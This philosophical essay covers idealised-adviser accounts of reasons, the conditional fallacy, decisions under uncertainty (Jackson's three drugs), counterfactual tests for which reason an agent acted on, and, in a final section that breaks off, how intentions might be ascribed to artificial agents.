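Bernie needs to know that his glass contains petrol, not what every possible life is like, and he can learn about the petrol without living through anything. How he learns it matters little, since a label, a smell or a shout would each stop him drinking. He also has no reason to distrust his informed self, who is the same man a moment later and still wants a gin and tonic.

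Murphy suggests that a theory might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections if it required the agent to have less information. This helps only partly in Nora's case. However she learns that Tom started the fire, she can no longer sensibly hope to prove him innocent. But what she wants next might well depend on whether Tom told her in tears or she read it in a gloating newspaper report. She also cannot correct only this belief, because if Tom is guilty, witnesses she has called liars for fifteen years may have told the truth, and some of her friends may have known. To decide what to do with the rest of her life, she has to compare careers she has never tried, and at that point the objections to full information begin to apply to her case.

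Enoch's challenge applies to Bernie, because removing even one false belief is a correction. Lillehammer raises a similar problem for internalists. He argues that if some ways of deliberating are sound whatever a person wants, then she has reasons, independent of her desires, to deliberate in those ways. He accepts that this argument doesn't apply directly to removing false beliefs, since having her beliefs corrected isn't something she does. But the standard for correcting them doesn't come from her desires.

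An internalist can probably accept that much, because it is a standard for beliefs, not a reason for action. Bernie's desire for gin already makes the truth about his glass relevant, just as Nora's wish to free an innocent man does for the truth about Tom. But Bernie's desire doesn't justify crediting him with a taste for something he has never wanted.

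## When does asking what a better-informed agent would do give the wrong answer?

We can discover that Bernie has a reason to put down his glass by imagining a Bernie who knows it contains petrol. This works because the petrol is there whether or not he knows about it. But people have some reasons only because they are ignorant or irrational. If we imagine a person without these faults, those reasons disappear, and we may wrongly conclude that she never had them.

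### The squash player

The standard example comes from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost a humiliating match, and she is so angry that if she crossed the court to shake hands, she would smash her racquet into her opponent's face. So she has a reason not to cross. But if she were fully rational, she wouldn't be in danger of hitting anyone, and she would go over and shake hands. So if her reasons were whatever would move a fully rational version of her, she would have no reason to stay away.

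Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. The conditional fallacy is to define a thing by what would happen under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing. It is like defining an empty room as one in which a person standing inside would find nobody, since the person's presence would mean the room was no longer empty. Shope found the fallacy in the work of several theorists of knowledge and in ethics, including in John Rawls's definition of "good".

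Williams used an objection of this kind against McDowell, who thought we should imagine the agent as fully virtuous. Williams replied that a sensible adult takes account of how he falls short of virtue. A man who can't stop after one drink has a reason to avoid the pub, though a temperate man could go there safely. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, critics have raised the same objection against Williams, because people have some reasons only because they can't deliberate soundly. If I always make mistakes when I add up my accounts, I have a reason to hire an accountant, which I wouldn't have if I reasoned faultlessly.

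### A reason to find out

The test also gives the wrong answer when someone has a reason to seek information he lacks. Suppose Bernie notices that his drink smells odd. He has a reason to ask what is in the glass, but he would have no reason to ask if he already knew.

Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses Kate Manne's attempt to deal with this case. On Manne's view, a person has a reason to do something only if she would become somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. By the end of a full conversation, Bernie would know about the petrol and wouldn't want to inquire. Manne suggests considering a shorter conversation, in which the adviser says only that the drink isn't what Bernie thinks it is and recommends finding out what it is.

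Hyun accepts that this deals with the petrol case, but describes another that it doesn't. A woman is lonely, so she has a reason to ring an old friend, but even the briefest conversation exhausts her for weeks. After talking to the adviser, she wouldn't want to ring anybody. The example is far-fetched, but it has the same structure as the squash player's, because the conversation that is supposed to reveal her reason removes it.

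### Asking for advice

Michael Smith's solution is to ask the idealised agent for advice instead of following her example. The two models are easy to confuse:

On the **example model**, A has reason to do X in circumstances C if and only if A's idealised self would want to do X herself in C. On the **advice model**, A has reason to do X in C if and only if A's idealised self would want A to do X in C.

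A fully rational version of the squash player would want to shake hands if she were on the court herself. But she would also know how angry the actual player is, and would want that player to leave and calm down. The advice model therefore gives the right answer, because it is about what the idealised agent would want the actual agent to do. Full-information accounts such as Railton's already take this form.

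The advice model may also give Bernie a reason to inquire, since his informed self would want him to avoid the petrol, and inquiring is one way to avoid it. But the model is less successful when nothing is wrong. Before a transfusion, a nurse checks that the blood in the bag matches the patient's blood group. Suppose it does this time. Her informed self knows this and would rather she skipped the check to save two minutes, yet she surely has a reason to check.

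Two other objections to the model concern its connection with motivation. Matthew Bedke asks why the idealised self would have any desires about what the actual self does. This reverses our earlier question of why Nora should care what an informed Nora wants. A perfectly calm squash player, for example, has no temper to worry about and poses no danger to her opponent.

Teresa Robertson's *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* discusses Railton's formulation, which appeals to what someone would want himself to want if he contemplated his present situation. But one can contemplate a person's situation without caring about it. We could answer Bedke by giving the adviser the actual player's concerns, including her wish not to hurt anybody. This seems fine for the squash player, who needs only to calm down. It is harder to defend if becoming ideal would also change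 what she cares about. We also can't just stipulate that the adviser wants the player to do whatever she has reason to do, because the model was supposed to explain what that is.

Robert Johnson objects that the advice model isn't a form of internalism, because it connects reasons with advice rather than motivation. The ideal player wants the actual player to leave the court, but it doesn't follow that anybody is motivated to leave. Sobel similarly argues that, on this model, the player could have a reason to leave that couldn't explain either her or her ideal self leaving.

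Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies with a version of the model in which the adviser holds fixed what the agent is capable of and any of the agent's desires that don't depend on her other desires. If the agent wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to get to the beach, but the bus goes elsewhere, the adviser can discard the wish to take the bus but not the wish to get to the beach. Tubert also requires that it be possible for the agent, in her actual circumstances, to act for the reason in question.

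This answers Johnson and Sobel in the case of the squash player, because people who know they have a bad temper sometimes walk away for that reason. But it doesn't work for every reason. In Schroeder's example, a man named Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they surprise him. The fact that his friends are hiding in the next room is a reason for him to go in, but he can't go in for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil it. Anyone who thinks Nate has this reason should reject Tubert's requirement.

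Tubert's adviser may also make too many allowances for the agent's limits. Tubert argues that the adviser would never recommend something for a reason the agent could not recognise or respond to, and concludes that the advice model leaves no room for external reasons. But suppose a cruel man is incapable of responding to his wife's unhappiness. An externalist will say that this is a fault in him, and that an adviser who takes it as given is no longer asking what reasons he has. Even in the squash player's case, it seems more natural to say that courtesy gives her a reason to shake hands, but that the danger outweighs it. Smith and Philip Pettit say instead that she has no reason to do it at all.

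### Three drugs

A case that Frank Jackson published in 1991 poses a more serious problem, which the advice model does not help to solve. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has an unpleasant but not dangerous skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

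Suppose, for illustration, that partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100, and death −1000, and that the effect of A is certain. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Give B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Give C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of giving B is half of 100 plus half of −1000, which is −450, and the same goes for C. So Jill should give A. This result doesn't depend on how terrible death is. Even if the wrong drug did nothing and we counted that as 0, B and C would each have an expected value of only 50, which is less than A's.

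But a fully informed adviser would never recommend A. She would want Jill to give B if B is the cure, and C if C is the cure. Jill can work this out without knowing which of the two is the cure. So if she tries to do what her informed self would want, she can be sure only that she shouldn't give A, even though A is the only sensible drug to give.

Knowing how little Jill knows doesn't help the adviser. The adviser has to allow for the squash player's temper because it changes what would happen if she crossed the court. Jill's ignorance makes no such difference, because John would recover completely if she gave him the right drug, even though she would have chosen it by luck.

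The same figures determine whether Jill should find out more before choosing a drug. If she knew which drug was the cure, she could give it and get 100. Without that knowledge, the best she can expect is 80, so the value of perfect information is 20. She should test first if a test would settle the matter and its delay and discomfort would lower the value of the outcome by 5, but she should give A straight away if they would lower it by 30.

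A less reliable test may be worth nothing. Suppose its result is right nine times out of ten, whichever drug is the cure. If it pointed to C, the expected value of giving C would be 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000, or −10. Jill would still give A whatever the test showed, so the test would be pointless. If the test were right 99 times in 100, that expected value would be 89, and the test would be worth 9. Jill should give up the safe drug only if she is more than 98% sure which of the other drugs is the cure.

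Somebody who already knows everything cannot use any of this reasoning. Information has no value to Jill's informed self or the nurse's, because neither has any uncertainty to remove.

### Jackson against Smith

In an essay published alongside Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Jackson used the drug case against the theory Smith had defended thirty years earlier. On that theory, the right thing to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational, which includes having all the relevant true beliefs. If Jill ought to give the safe drug, the theory is false, because she would not want to give it if she had all the relevant true beliefs.

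Suppose instead that Jill ought to give whichever drug is in fact the cure. Then Smith has trouble explaining why a conscientious doctor gives the safe drug. She presumably gives it because she believes that doing so is right. But on Smith's account, believing this means believing that she would want to give the drug if she were fully rational, and she knows she wouldn't. Jackson recommends dropping the requirement of full information, and says he has always been puzzled about why Smith included it.

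Smith's own essay provides the basis for a different reply. He says that his book was about objective reasons. To find out what someone has subjective reason to do, we can combine how desirable each outcome is with how likely she thinks it is, or how likely she would think it was if she had responded properly to her evidence. This is the calculation that gave 80 and −450. The desires of Jill's idealised self still determine how good the outcomes are, but the probabilities come from Jill. So Smith can avoid recommending a reckless gamble, as long as he doesn't assume that Jill should do whatever her informed self would want her to do.

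### Objectivism and perspectivism

Objectivism about "ought" is the view that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not she could know them. G. E. Moore, Judith Thomson and Peter Graham have defended it. According to perspectivism, what she ought to do depends on her epistemic position. Some perspectivists take this to mean her actual beliefs. Others, such as Kiesewetter in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011), take it to mean the evidence available to her, because otherwise Nora could escape an obligation just by refusing to believe the evidence against Tom.

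Philosophers often introduce the dispute with Thomson's light switch case. In the version from Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018), Billy flips a light switch, which sets off an unforeseeable flash next door that burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson held that Billy was morally obligated not to flip the switch. T. M. Scanlon and others think that flipping it was permissible, because Billy couldn't have known about the flash.

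Many people find Thomson's verdict hard to accept, but she can soften it by distinguishing what Billy ought to do from what we can blame him for. She can say that Billy did something he ought not to have done, but was blameless and perfectly rational. This isn't absurd, since Billy might well say afterwards that he wishes he had left the switch alone, and that doing so would have been right.

Objectivists similarly say that Jill ought to give the drug that is in fact the cure, but that we would rightly blame her if she took the risk. This is less convincing than it was for Billy. Billy falsely believes that flipping the switch will do no harm, so an objectivist can say that he is trying to do what he ought and failing because of his mistake. Jill has no false belief, and she chooses A knowing that it isn't the best drug.

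Kiesewetter uses this to argue that objectivism can't guide people who are uncertain. He assumes, as most philosophers do, that it is irrational not to intend what you believe you ought to do. If Jill is an objectivist, she believes she ought to give either B or C, and therefore ought not to give A. So rationality would require her to intend not to give A, which leaves only drugs that might kill John. In 2008 Thomson modified her view so that, roughly, only facts that some human could know are relevant. On that view, Billy seems to have done nothing wrong, since nobody could have predicted the flash. But the change doesn't help Jill if a chemist she can't contact knows which drug is which.

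An objectivist could reply that people who are uncertain should weigh how badly wrong they might go, rather than simply do what they believe they ought to do. This is good advice for Jill, but a rule of weighing the risks given what she knows looks very like a perspectivist account of what she ought to do. Philosophers still debate whether objectivists can do better. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, concludes that recent attempts to reconcile objectivism with guidance fail.

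Perspectivists disagree about whether facts a person can't know are reasons at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Errol Lord applies the constraint only to the reasons that bear on what someone ought to do. On his view, the danger to Alice can be a reason for Billy not to flip the switch, though it has no effect on what he ought to do. Kiesewetter thinks the danger is only a potential reason, which would become an actual one if it came within Billy's reach. Lord's view is easier to combine with Schroeder's claim that Ronnie already has a reason to go to the party. On Kiesewetter's view, Ronnie has no such reason unless the fact that there will be dancing is within his reach.

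### The problem of advice

Perspectivists also face a difficulty when someone knows more than the agent. Suppose a pharmacist who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This sounds true. But on a perspectivist view, Jill ought to give A until the pharmacist speaks, so his statement seems to be false, or at best to become true because he made it.

A related puzzle is that when Jill looks up the drugs, she seems to be trying to discover what she ought to do, not to change it. A perspectivist has a partial answer. Looking up the drugs is one of Jill's options, and if it is easy enough, it has a higher expected value than giving A at once. So she ought to look them up first, and then give whichever drug her new evidence favours. This explains why she should inquire, but it doesn't capture the thought that which drug she ought to give was already settled before she looked.

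Kiesewetter hopes to solve both problems by attending to the times at which "ought" judgments apply. Other philosophers extend a person's perspective to include facts she could find out. If the pharmacist is in the next room, perhaps Jill already ought to give treatment C. Fassio points out in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration* that a person may be able to find out each of several facts but not all of them together. Suppose Jill has time to ring only one of two colleagues, and one would give her strong evidence for B and the other equally strong evidence for C. Each piece of evidence is accessible, but the two support incompatible treatments.

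### Does "ought" have two senses?

A natural way to end the dispute is to distinguish two senses of "ought", so that Jill ought to give the cure relative to all the facts and ought to give A relative to what she knows. Parfit and Schroeder both draw roughly this distinction.

Jackson thinks this proposal makes a real moral disagreement disappear by relabelling it. We could also invent one "ought" for people who think only consequences matter and another for people who don't, but this wouldn't settle what either group should do. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because those two groups would recommend different actions to someone who knew all the facts, whereas objectivists such as Graham agree with Jackson that a reasonable doctor in Jill's position would give A. So it is less clear what Jackson and the objectivists still disagree about.

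Kiesewetter's objection is harder to answer. Jill can consistently believe that relative to one body of information she ought to give C, and that relative to another she ought not to, but she can't rationally intend both to give it and not to give it. When she asks what she ought to do, she needs one answer. A defender of two senses of "ought" can say that she gets it from the sense relative to her evidence. This seems right, but a defender who says it accepts the perspectivist's main point about deciding. The other sense is still useful for describing what Jill would like to know, and for saying afterwards which treatment would have been best.

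### What should the doctor ask, and what should an adviser say?

If Jill asks which drug an ideally informed doctor would give, she gets no usable answer, and what little she can work out counts against A. She does better to ask which drug is best given her evidence, and whether it is worth finding out more before deciding. Perspectivism fits these questions well. On the two-sense proposal, she can also ask which drug is really the cure, but she may have to decide without finding out.

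The pharmacist should tell Jill that C is the cure, whichever theory is correct. Objectivists can explain most simply why "You ought to give C" sounds true when he says it. But even if he has no time to explain, Jill can treat his word as evidence, so his advice can also change what she ought to do on the perspectivist view.

But unlike the pharmacist, most advisers don't know the answer. Eric Wiland argues in *Good advice and rational action* (2000) that we can't find out what our fully rational selves would advise, and that we take advice only from other people. Suppose Jill asks a senior colleague who doesn't know which drug is the cure either. The colleague should tell her to give A. An objectivist has to say that "You ought to give A" is false, although it is what a good adviser would say. Jackson mentions financial advisers, who often ought to recommend shares that they know won't bring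 the highest return, because the best performers will be among the speculative shares, which could also lose the most. So objectivism accounts well for advice from people who know the answer, but not for advice from people who are as uncertain as we are.

Nora is about to sell her house to pay for an appeal. One of her friends knows that Tom started the fire, because he saw it happen, and should tell her. Another has only begun to doubt Tom's innocence. A fully informed Nora would not need to read the police file, but the doubtful friend should still advise the actual Nora to read it before she sells.

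## Can counterfactuals show which reason an agent acted on?

Nora has a good reason to read the police file before she sells her house, because it may show that Tom is guilty. But she might read it for a different reason, such as to find a procedural mistake to use in the appeal. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it because of that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this point central to Davidson's argument that reasons are causes.

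Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* illustrates the problem with Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago, meeting Carol and meeting Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. She knows that both reasons favour the trip, so their favouring it can't explain why she acts on only one. Davidson's answer was that "because" has its ordinary causal meaning when we say that Amelie went because she wanted to see Carol. On his view, her wish to see Carol, together with her belief that Carol is in Chicago, caused her to go, and her wish to see Steve didn't.

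We can't directly observe which of an agent's motives caused an action, so we need some way to tell. The simplest test is to ask whether Amelie would have gone to Chicago without the belief or desire in question. Suppose for the moment that her only motive was to see Carol, although she also knew that Chicago has a famous art museum. She would still have gone if she had heard that the museum was shut, but she would have stayed at home if she had heard that Carol had moved to Boston, so the test correctly identifies seeing Carol as her reason.

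Even when an agent has a single motive, the test counts too many things as reasons she acted on. Amelie would also have stayed at home if she had believed that a blizzard had closed the airport, but the airport's being open wasn't her reason for going to Chicago. Her belief that it was open only meant that nothing was stopping her, just as Jane's worry about her sister might only have given her an excuse to open the letter. The test identifies what an action depended on, but not which of those things the agent saw as favouring it.

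### Two motives and a spare

Suppose Amelie would also like to see Steve. Capraru says that if we took away only her reason to see Carol, she would still have her reason to see Steve but, other things being equal, wouldn't go. This may be true of Amelie, but it doesn't follow from the fact that she is going only to see Carol. She might have gone to see Steve if Carol had been away. Her wish to see him would then be a standby motive, one that plays no part in the trip but would take over if the first motive dropped out. In that case, the simple test would wrongly imply that seeing Carol wasn't her reason, because she would have gone even without her wish to see Carol.

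The test does even worse if Amelie goes to see both friends and either would have been enough. Philosophers call an action like this overdetermined. Since she would have gone without either motive, the test implies that she went for neither. We could try to repair it by removing both motives at once, but this doesn't distinguish an overdetermined trip from one with a standby motive:

| | Amelie goes to see both | Amelie goes to see Carol, with Steve on standby |
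|---|---|---|
| If she didn't want to see Carol | She goes | She goes |
| If she didn't want to see Steve | She goes | She goes |
| If she didn't want to see either | She stays | She stays |

The answers are the same in both columns, although her reasons are different. Similarly, a hospital with a backup generator would still have its lights on if the mains failed, but it doesn't follow that the mains aren't powering them now.

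Asking how Amelie would have gone tells us more than asking only whether she would have. Suppose Carol moves to another suburb the day before, and Amelie changes her hotel to be near her. If Steve is only on standby, Amelie won't change anything when he moves. If she is going to see both of them, she will probably make room for him in her plans. Di Nucci reports Frankfurt's view that purposive behaviour adjusts to compensate for things that would otherwise interfere with it. What an agent adjusts to is therefore a clue to her purpose, though a less useful one for acts like signing a petition, which leave little time to adjust.

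### The right result by the wrong route

Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip and the other man falls. Without this desire he would have held on, so the desire passes the simple test. But he didn't let go for that reason, because he didn't let go intentionally.

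Philosophers call this causal deviance, because the desire causes the desired result but in the wrong way. Roderick Chisholm gave another example. A nephew who wants to inherit a fortune is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so agitated that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The uncle would be alive if his nephew hadn't wanted to kill him, but the nephew didn't run him over in order to inherit. He was driving to the house for that reason, but the collision was an accident.

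In 1963 Davidson hoped that someone would be able to state sufficient conditions for acting intentionally. He later acknowledged that his 1973 essay, the one with the climber, contradicted this "optimistic footnote". He still thought that an agent's desire and belief must cause her action in the right way, but he didn't think anyone could define the right way. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser have since proposed that an agent's plan must guide what she does.

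Di Nucci thinks the missing element is control. This suggests a better counterfactual question: if the climber had changed his mind as the rope began to slip, would he still have dropped the other man? He would have, because he could no longer control his hands. A climber who was letting go on purpose could have tightened his grip.

Appealing to control works less well for deviance that begins after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which tramples her to death. According to Di Nucci, it is implausible that the man killed her intentionally, because nobody can really control a herd of wild pigs. But suppose the man had known about the pigs and had fired into the air to make them stampede. He would then have killed her intentionally, because the stampede would have been part of his plan, even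 though the pigs would have been no easier to control. We also can't use control to identify which reason somebody acted on, since Amelie controls her journey equally well whether she is going to see Carol, Steve or both.

### Would the action have failed?

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, asks about success instead. An intended effect is one that the agent acts in order to bring about, so if it doesn't occur, her action has at least partly failed. If an effect is only a side effect that she foresees, its absence doesn't make her action a failure. We can call this the test of failure. Duff applies it to Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. Even if Barrett expected deaths, his action wouldn't have failed if everyone had survived. (Duff doesn't think this excuses him. If Barrett was certain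 that people would die, he killed them intentionally, in the sense that he has to answer for their deaths, though he didn't act in order to kill them.)

The test of failure can separate the two columns of the table. Suppose Amelie sees Carol but misses Steve. Her trip has partly failed if she went to see both, but not if seeing Steve was only a standby reason for going. We can't tell which is true just from whether she is disappointed, because people are also disappointed to miss things they only hoped for on the way.

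Duff extends the test from the effects of an action to its circumstances, which makes it useful when the agent is mistaken. Suppose I take an umbrella that I believe is Ian's, and it turns out to be mine. If I took it because it was his, my action has failed. If I just wanted to keep dry, I won't mind. So my reaction to learning the truth is evidence of whether my false belief gave me my reason or was merely something I believed at the time.

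The best-known use of such tests compares two wartime pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the pair to Michael Bratman, who drew on earlier examples by Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. The terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. The strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory and expects to kill just as many civilians in the process. If all the civilians were out of town, the strategic bomber would still achieve his aim, but the terror bomber would not.

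In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett had asked whether each of a similar pair of bombers would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else we change. If we change only that belief, the terror bomber still thinks that his raid will lower morale, so both go ahead. If we also change everything that each would infer from it, both call off their raids, because the terror bomber infers that morale will hold, and the strategic bomber, who thinks that he can't hit the factory without killing civilians, infers that the factory will survive.

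Bennett separates the bombers by changing only their beliefs about what would result if nobody died, leaving alone their beliefs about what would have to happen for nobody to die. The terror bomber then calls off his raid, but the strategic bomber doesn't. The test of failure needs the same distinction. The strategic bomber would be sorry to hear that nobody had died, but only because it would suggest that his bombs had missed.

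Di Nucci complains in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the standard story tells us too little about what the bombers believe. If they agree about what each raid would achieve, it is puzzling that one of them sets out to kill civilians. Di Nucci is criticising a moral argument based on the two cases, but his complaint also affects the counterfactual tests. We can't say what the terror bomber would have done in other circumstances until we know why he preferred this raid to an attack on the factory.

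### Victims who only seem dead

Bennett also noticed that the terror bomber could deny that he intended anyone to die. He only needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. If they all turned out to be alive the day after the surrender, his raid would still have worked. Both tests therefore seem to make their deaths a side effect. Bennett himself finds this absurd. By the same reasoning, an arsonist could claim that he intended the building to be in ashes only until the insurance company paid.

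Some of these fine distinctions are reasonable, so we can't refuse to draw them all. Bennett imagines a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He is sure that the union will never recover, but he wouldn't mind if it did in January. It seems that he didn't intend to destroy it for good.

Duff faces a similar problem with someone who decapitates a woman, Pat, to test a new guillotine and denies that he intended to kill her. Duff tentatively answers that a person who intends one effect also intends another if the first can't possibly occur without the second. This gives the right result for Pat. It also seems right about the union, which could in principle re-form in January, whereas people whom a bomb has blown to pieces can't revive. But the test may count too many effects as intended. If some civilians live right against the factory wall, the factory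 can't possibly blow up without killing them either, so the strategic bomber would intend their deaths too. Duff admits that he is uncertain and that the line between intended and unintended effects may be partly indeterminate.

A simpler reply is that the terror bomber intends to make the civilians seem dead by killing them. *Plans and their Accomplishment* accepts this for the ordinary case, but not for more sophisticated ones. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that this reply may also imply that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence intends to kill, and not just to stop him. *Bennett, intention and the DDE* (2017) defends the reply and argues that attempts to refute it rely on a mistaken test question.

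An everyday example supports this last diagnosis. I take the bus to work. If a neighbour had given me a lift, I would have got there just as well, and nothing I cared about would have gone wrong. I still intended to take the bus, so people can intend a means without needing that particular one. We might answer that my plan to take the bus would have failed, but we can say this only if we already know that the bus was part of my plan. Similarly, we need to know how the terror bomber planned to make people seem dead before we can say what would have counted as failure. What a person who kills in self-defence intends may also depend on exactly what she decided to do.

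Gilbert Harman, whom Bennett discusses, raised a different worry, that the test question can make intentions look more precise than they are. If the bomber has never thought about the difference between being dead and seeming dead, he doesn't intend one rather than the other, however he would have behaved. Bennett replies that the bomber needs only a passing thought of the difference, and that asking him the test question could prompt it. But if the question gives him the thought, his answer is poor evidence of what he intended when he took off.

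### What would she admit if she were honest?

The bombers presumably know what they are after, but people with hidden motives may not. Ladner deals with such people by idealising their self-knowledge. He holds that an unconscious motive that helped to cause an action contributes to the intention behind it if the agent would believe the motive was her reason for the action, were she self-aware and honest about that motive.

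In one of Ladner's examples, a man builds a birdhouse because, he says, he loves birds. He also has an unconscious wish to get away from his wife and children, and he wouldn't be building the birdhouse without it. When he notices how peaceful it is, he tells himself this is just a welcome side effect. Ladner thinks the man would recognise the wish to get away as his main reason if he were honest with himself. Booth, by contrast, wouldn't count his unconscious resentment of his father among his reasons for shooting Lincoln.

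But honesty might change the motive. Ladner concedes that if Brutus faced his envy of Caesar, he might be ashamed and call off the assassination. Asking what an honest Brutus would do therefore commits the conditional fallacy. Ladner avoids this by asking what Brutus would believe about his motive. But once Brutus admits his envy, he may also stop feeling it, and sincerely report that Caesar's popularity doesn't bother him. So the question has to be about the motive he had before he became honest, and he can answer it only by looking back.

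How much we can rely on his answer depends on what "self-aware and honest" means. If it means that Brutus can't be wrong about what moved him, he will certainly name the right reason, but then we learn only that his reason is whatever he would correctly say it was. If it means that he knows about his envy and isn't deceiving himself, he can still misjudge its influence, as people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments misjudged what had influenced them. Ladner also requires that the motive be a cause of the action, but this brings back the problem of deviance. Brutus's envy might have made him so irritable that he quarrelled with Caesar's friends and fell in with the conspirators. His envy would then have helped to cause the plot without being his reason for joining it.

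In practice, we can't question the idealised agent, and another person may talk the actual agent into agreeing. Ladner imagines Booth in prison, reading Freud, having some revealing dreams, and coming to believe that resentment of his father helped to cause the killing. Ladner stipulates that this belief is correct, but another prisoner who had never resented his father might read the same book and come to believe the same thing about himself. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people defended opinions they had never given, so a patient's agreement with her analyst isn't strong evidence by itself. Her denial isn't strong evidence either if she has a motive for not wanting to know.

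Behaviour that nobody has prompted is better evidence. Suppose the man's wife and children go away for a fortnight. If he loses interest in the birdhouse until they come back, he was probably building it to avoid them, whatever he says. If he finishes it in the empty house and spends his mornings watching the birds, his own explanation becomes more plausible.

### Evidence or definition?

Counterfactuals are better understood as evidence of which reason an agent acted on than as an account of what acting for a reason is. Amelie's reasons can differ even though she would have gone to Chicago in exactly the same circumstances, and the climber's desire makes a difference to what happens without being a reason he acts on. We might add further conditions about control or failure, but the pigs and bus examples suggest that we must already know a good deal about what the agent planned to apply these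 conditions.

Philosophers can accept this and still disagree about what the evidence shows. Davidson thinks it points to a causal relation, even if he can't fully define that relation. Capraru describes two alternatives. Carl Ginet thinks that Amelie goes in order to meet Carol if she intends to meet Carol by going, whether or not this intention causes her to go. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to her purpose, which they think can't be reduced to causes. Capraru objects that if reasons didn't cause actions, it would be an astonishing coincidence that people so often do what they have reason to do. Wilson has replied to a similar question that people with no objective don't even try to act, and that this is a fundamental fact about agency. His reply doesn't explain much, but it allows him, like Davidson, to expect people to behave differently when their reasons are different.

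Bennett is cautious about his own test for a similar reason. He says the difference between the two bombers' intentions corresponds to a difference in how certain beliefs would move them, but he doesn't claim that an intention is just a disposition of this kind.

If Nora opens the police file, we might notice whether she stops at the first procedural mistake or reads on to find out where Tom was on the night of the fire. If she stops, she was probably reading it for the appeal. But she may also have stopped because she was afraid of what she would read next.

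## How can intentions be ascribed to an artificial agent?

Artificial agents are computer programs that choose actions to take. Some learn by trial and error to play video games, and others are language models, which produce text and can sometimes operate other software. Engineers can watch what an agent does, much as we can watch whether Nora stops reading at the first procedural mistake. They can also change one thing about the agent's situation, run it again from the start and see what it does differently, which nobody can do with Nora. But it is less clear that an agent has reasons for them to find than that Nora does.

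### Does a program literally intend anything?

Daniel Dennett argued that we can properly say a system has beliefs and desires when treating it as a rational agent lets us predict what it will do. If you play chess against a computer, you do best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett meant this literally, because he held that having beliefs and desires, even for people, is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

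Other researchers take goals more literally. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains that these researchers assume a goal is a distinct state inside the system, which we could detect by examining its workings. If they are right, a program might behave just as if it wanted to win and still lack the goal of winning. Murray Shanahan, by contrast, has warned that words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" encourage us to think of language models as more like people than they are.

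Many researchers try to avoid the issue. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites a paper on manipulation that says only that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and another that leaves intention out of its definition of lying because nobody has clearly defined intention for language models. Ward and colleagues object that the meaning of "as if" is unclear, and they offer a definition of intention that observers can test. This makes the term less vague but doesn't fully answer Shanahan, because readers can still take a precisely defined word in its ordinary sense.

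### Bob's garage

Ward and colleagues want to define the intention with which an agent acts, as when someone writes with the intention of finishing a paper. Their first version is roughly this:

> An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was certain to cause the same outcome.

Duff asked whether an action would have failed if the outcome hadn't occurred, whereas this definition depends on whether the agent would still have any use for the action if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

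In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob values the payout at 100, the loss of his garage at −30, and the loss of Alice's car, which he is sorry about, at −10.

| | Payout | Garage | Car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sets the fire | 100 | −30 | −10 | 60 |
| Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
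| Bob does nothing, and the insurer pays anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bob does nothing, and the car burns anyway | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Bob does nothing, and lightning burns down the garage, along with the car | 100 | −30 | −10 | 60 |

Bob intends to get the payout, because if the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because if it were going to burn anyway, he would still rather set the fire. He does intend the garage to burn down, because that is how he gets the money. If lightning were about to burn it down, doing nothing would be exactly as good as setting the fire.

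The outcome an agent intends may not be the one that occurs. Suppose a surgical robot operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and he dies. The robot didn't intend his death, since he was already certain to die without surgery and it operated anyway. It intended him to survive, since it would have had no reason to operate if he had been sure to survive without surgery.

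### The donor, the spy and the coffee robot

The first version fails when an agent has several motives. A donor gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these benefits alone would be enough to make her give. Suppose each is worth 40 to her and the donation costs her 50, so giving is worth 120 − 50 = 70. If she kept her money and got one of the benefits anyway, she would have only 40, so she would still prefer to give. According to the first version, then, she doesn't intend any of them.

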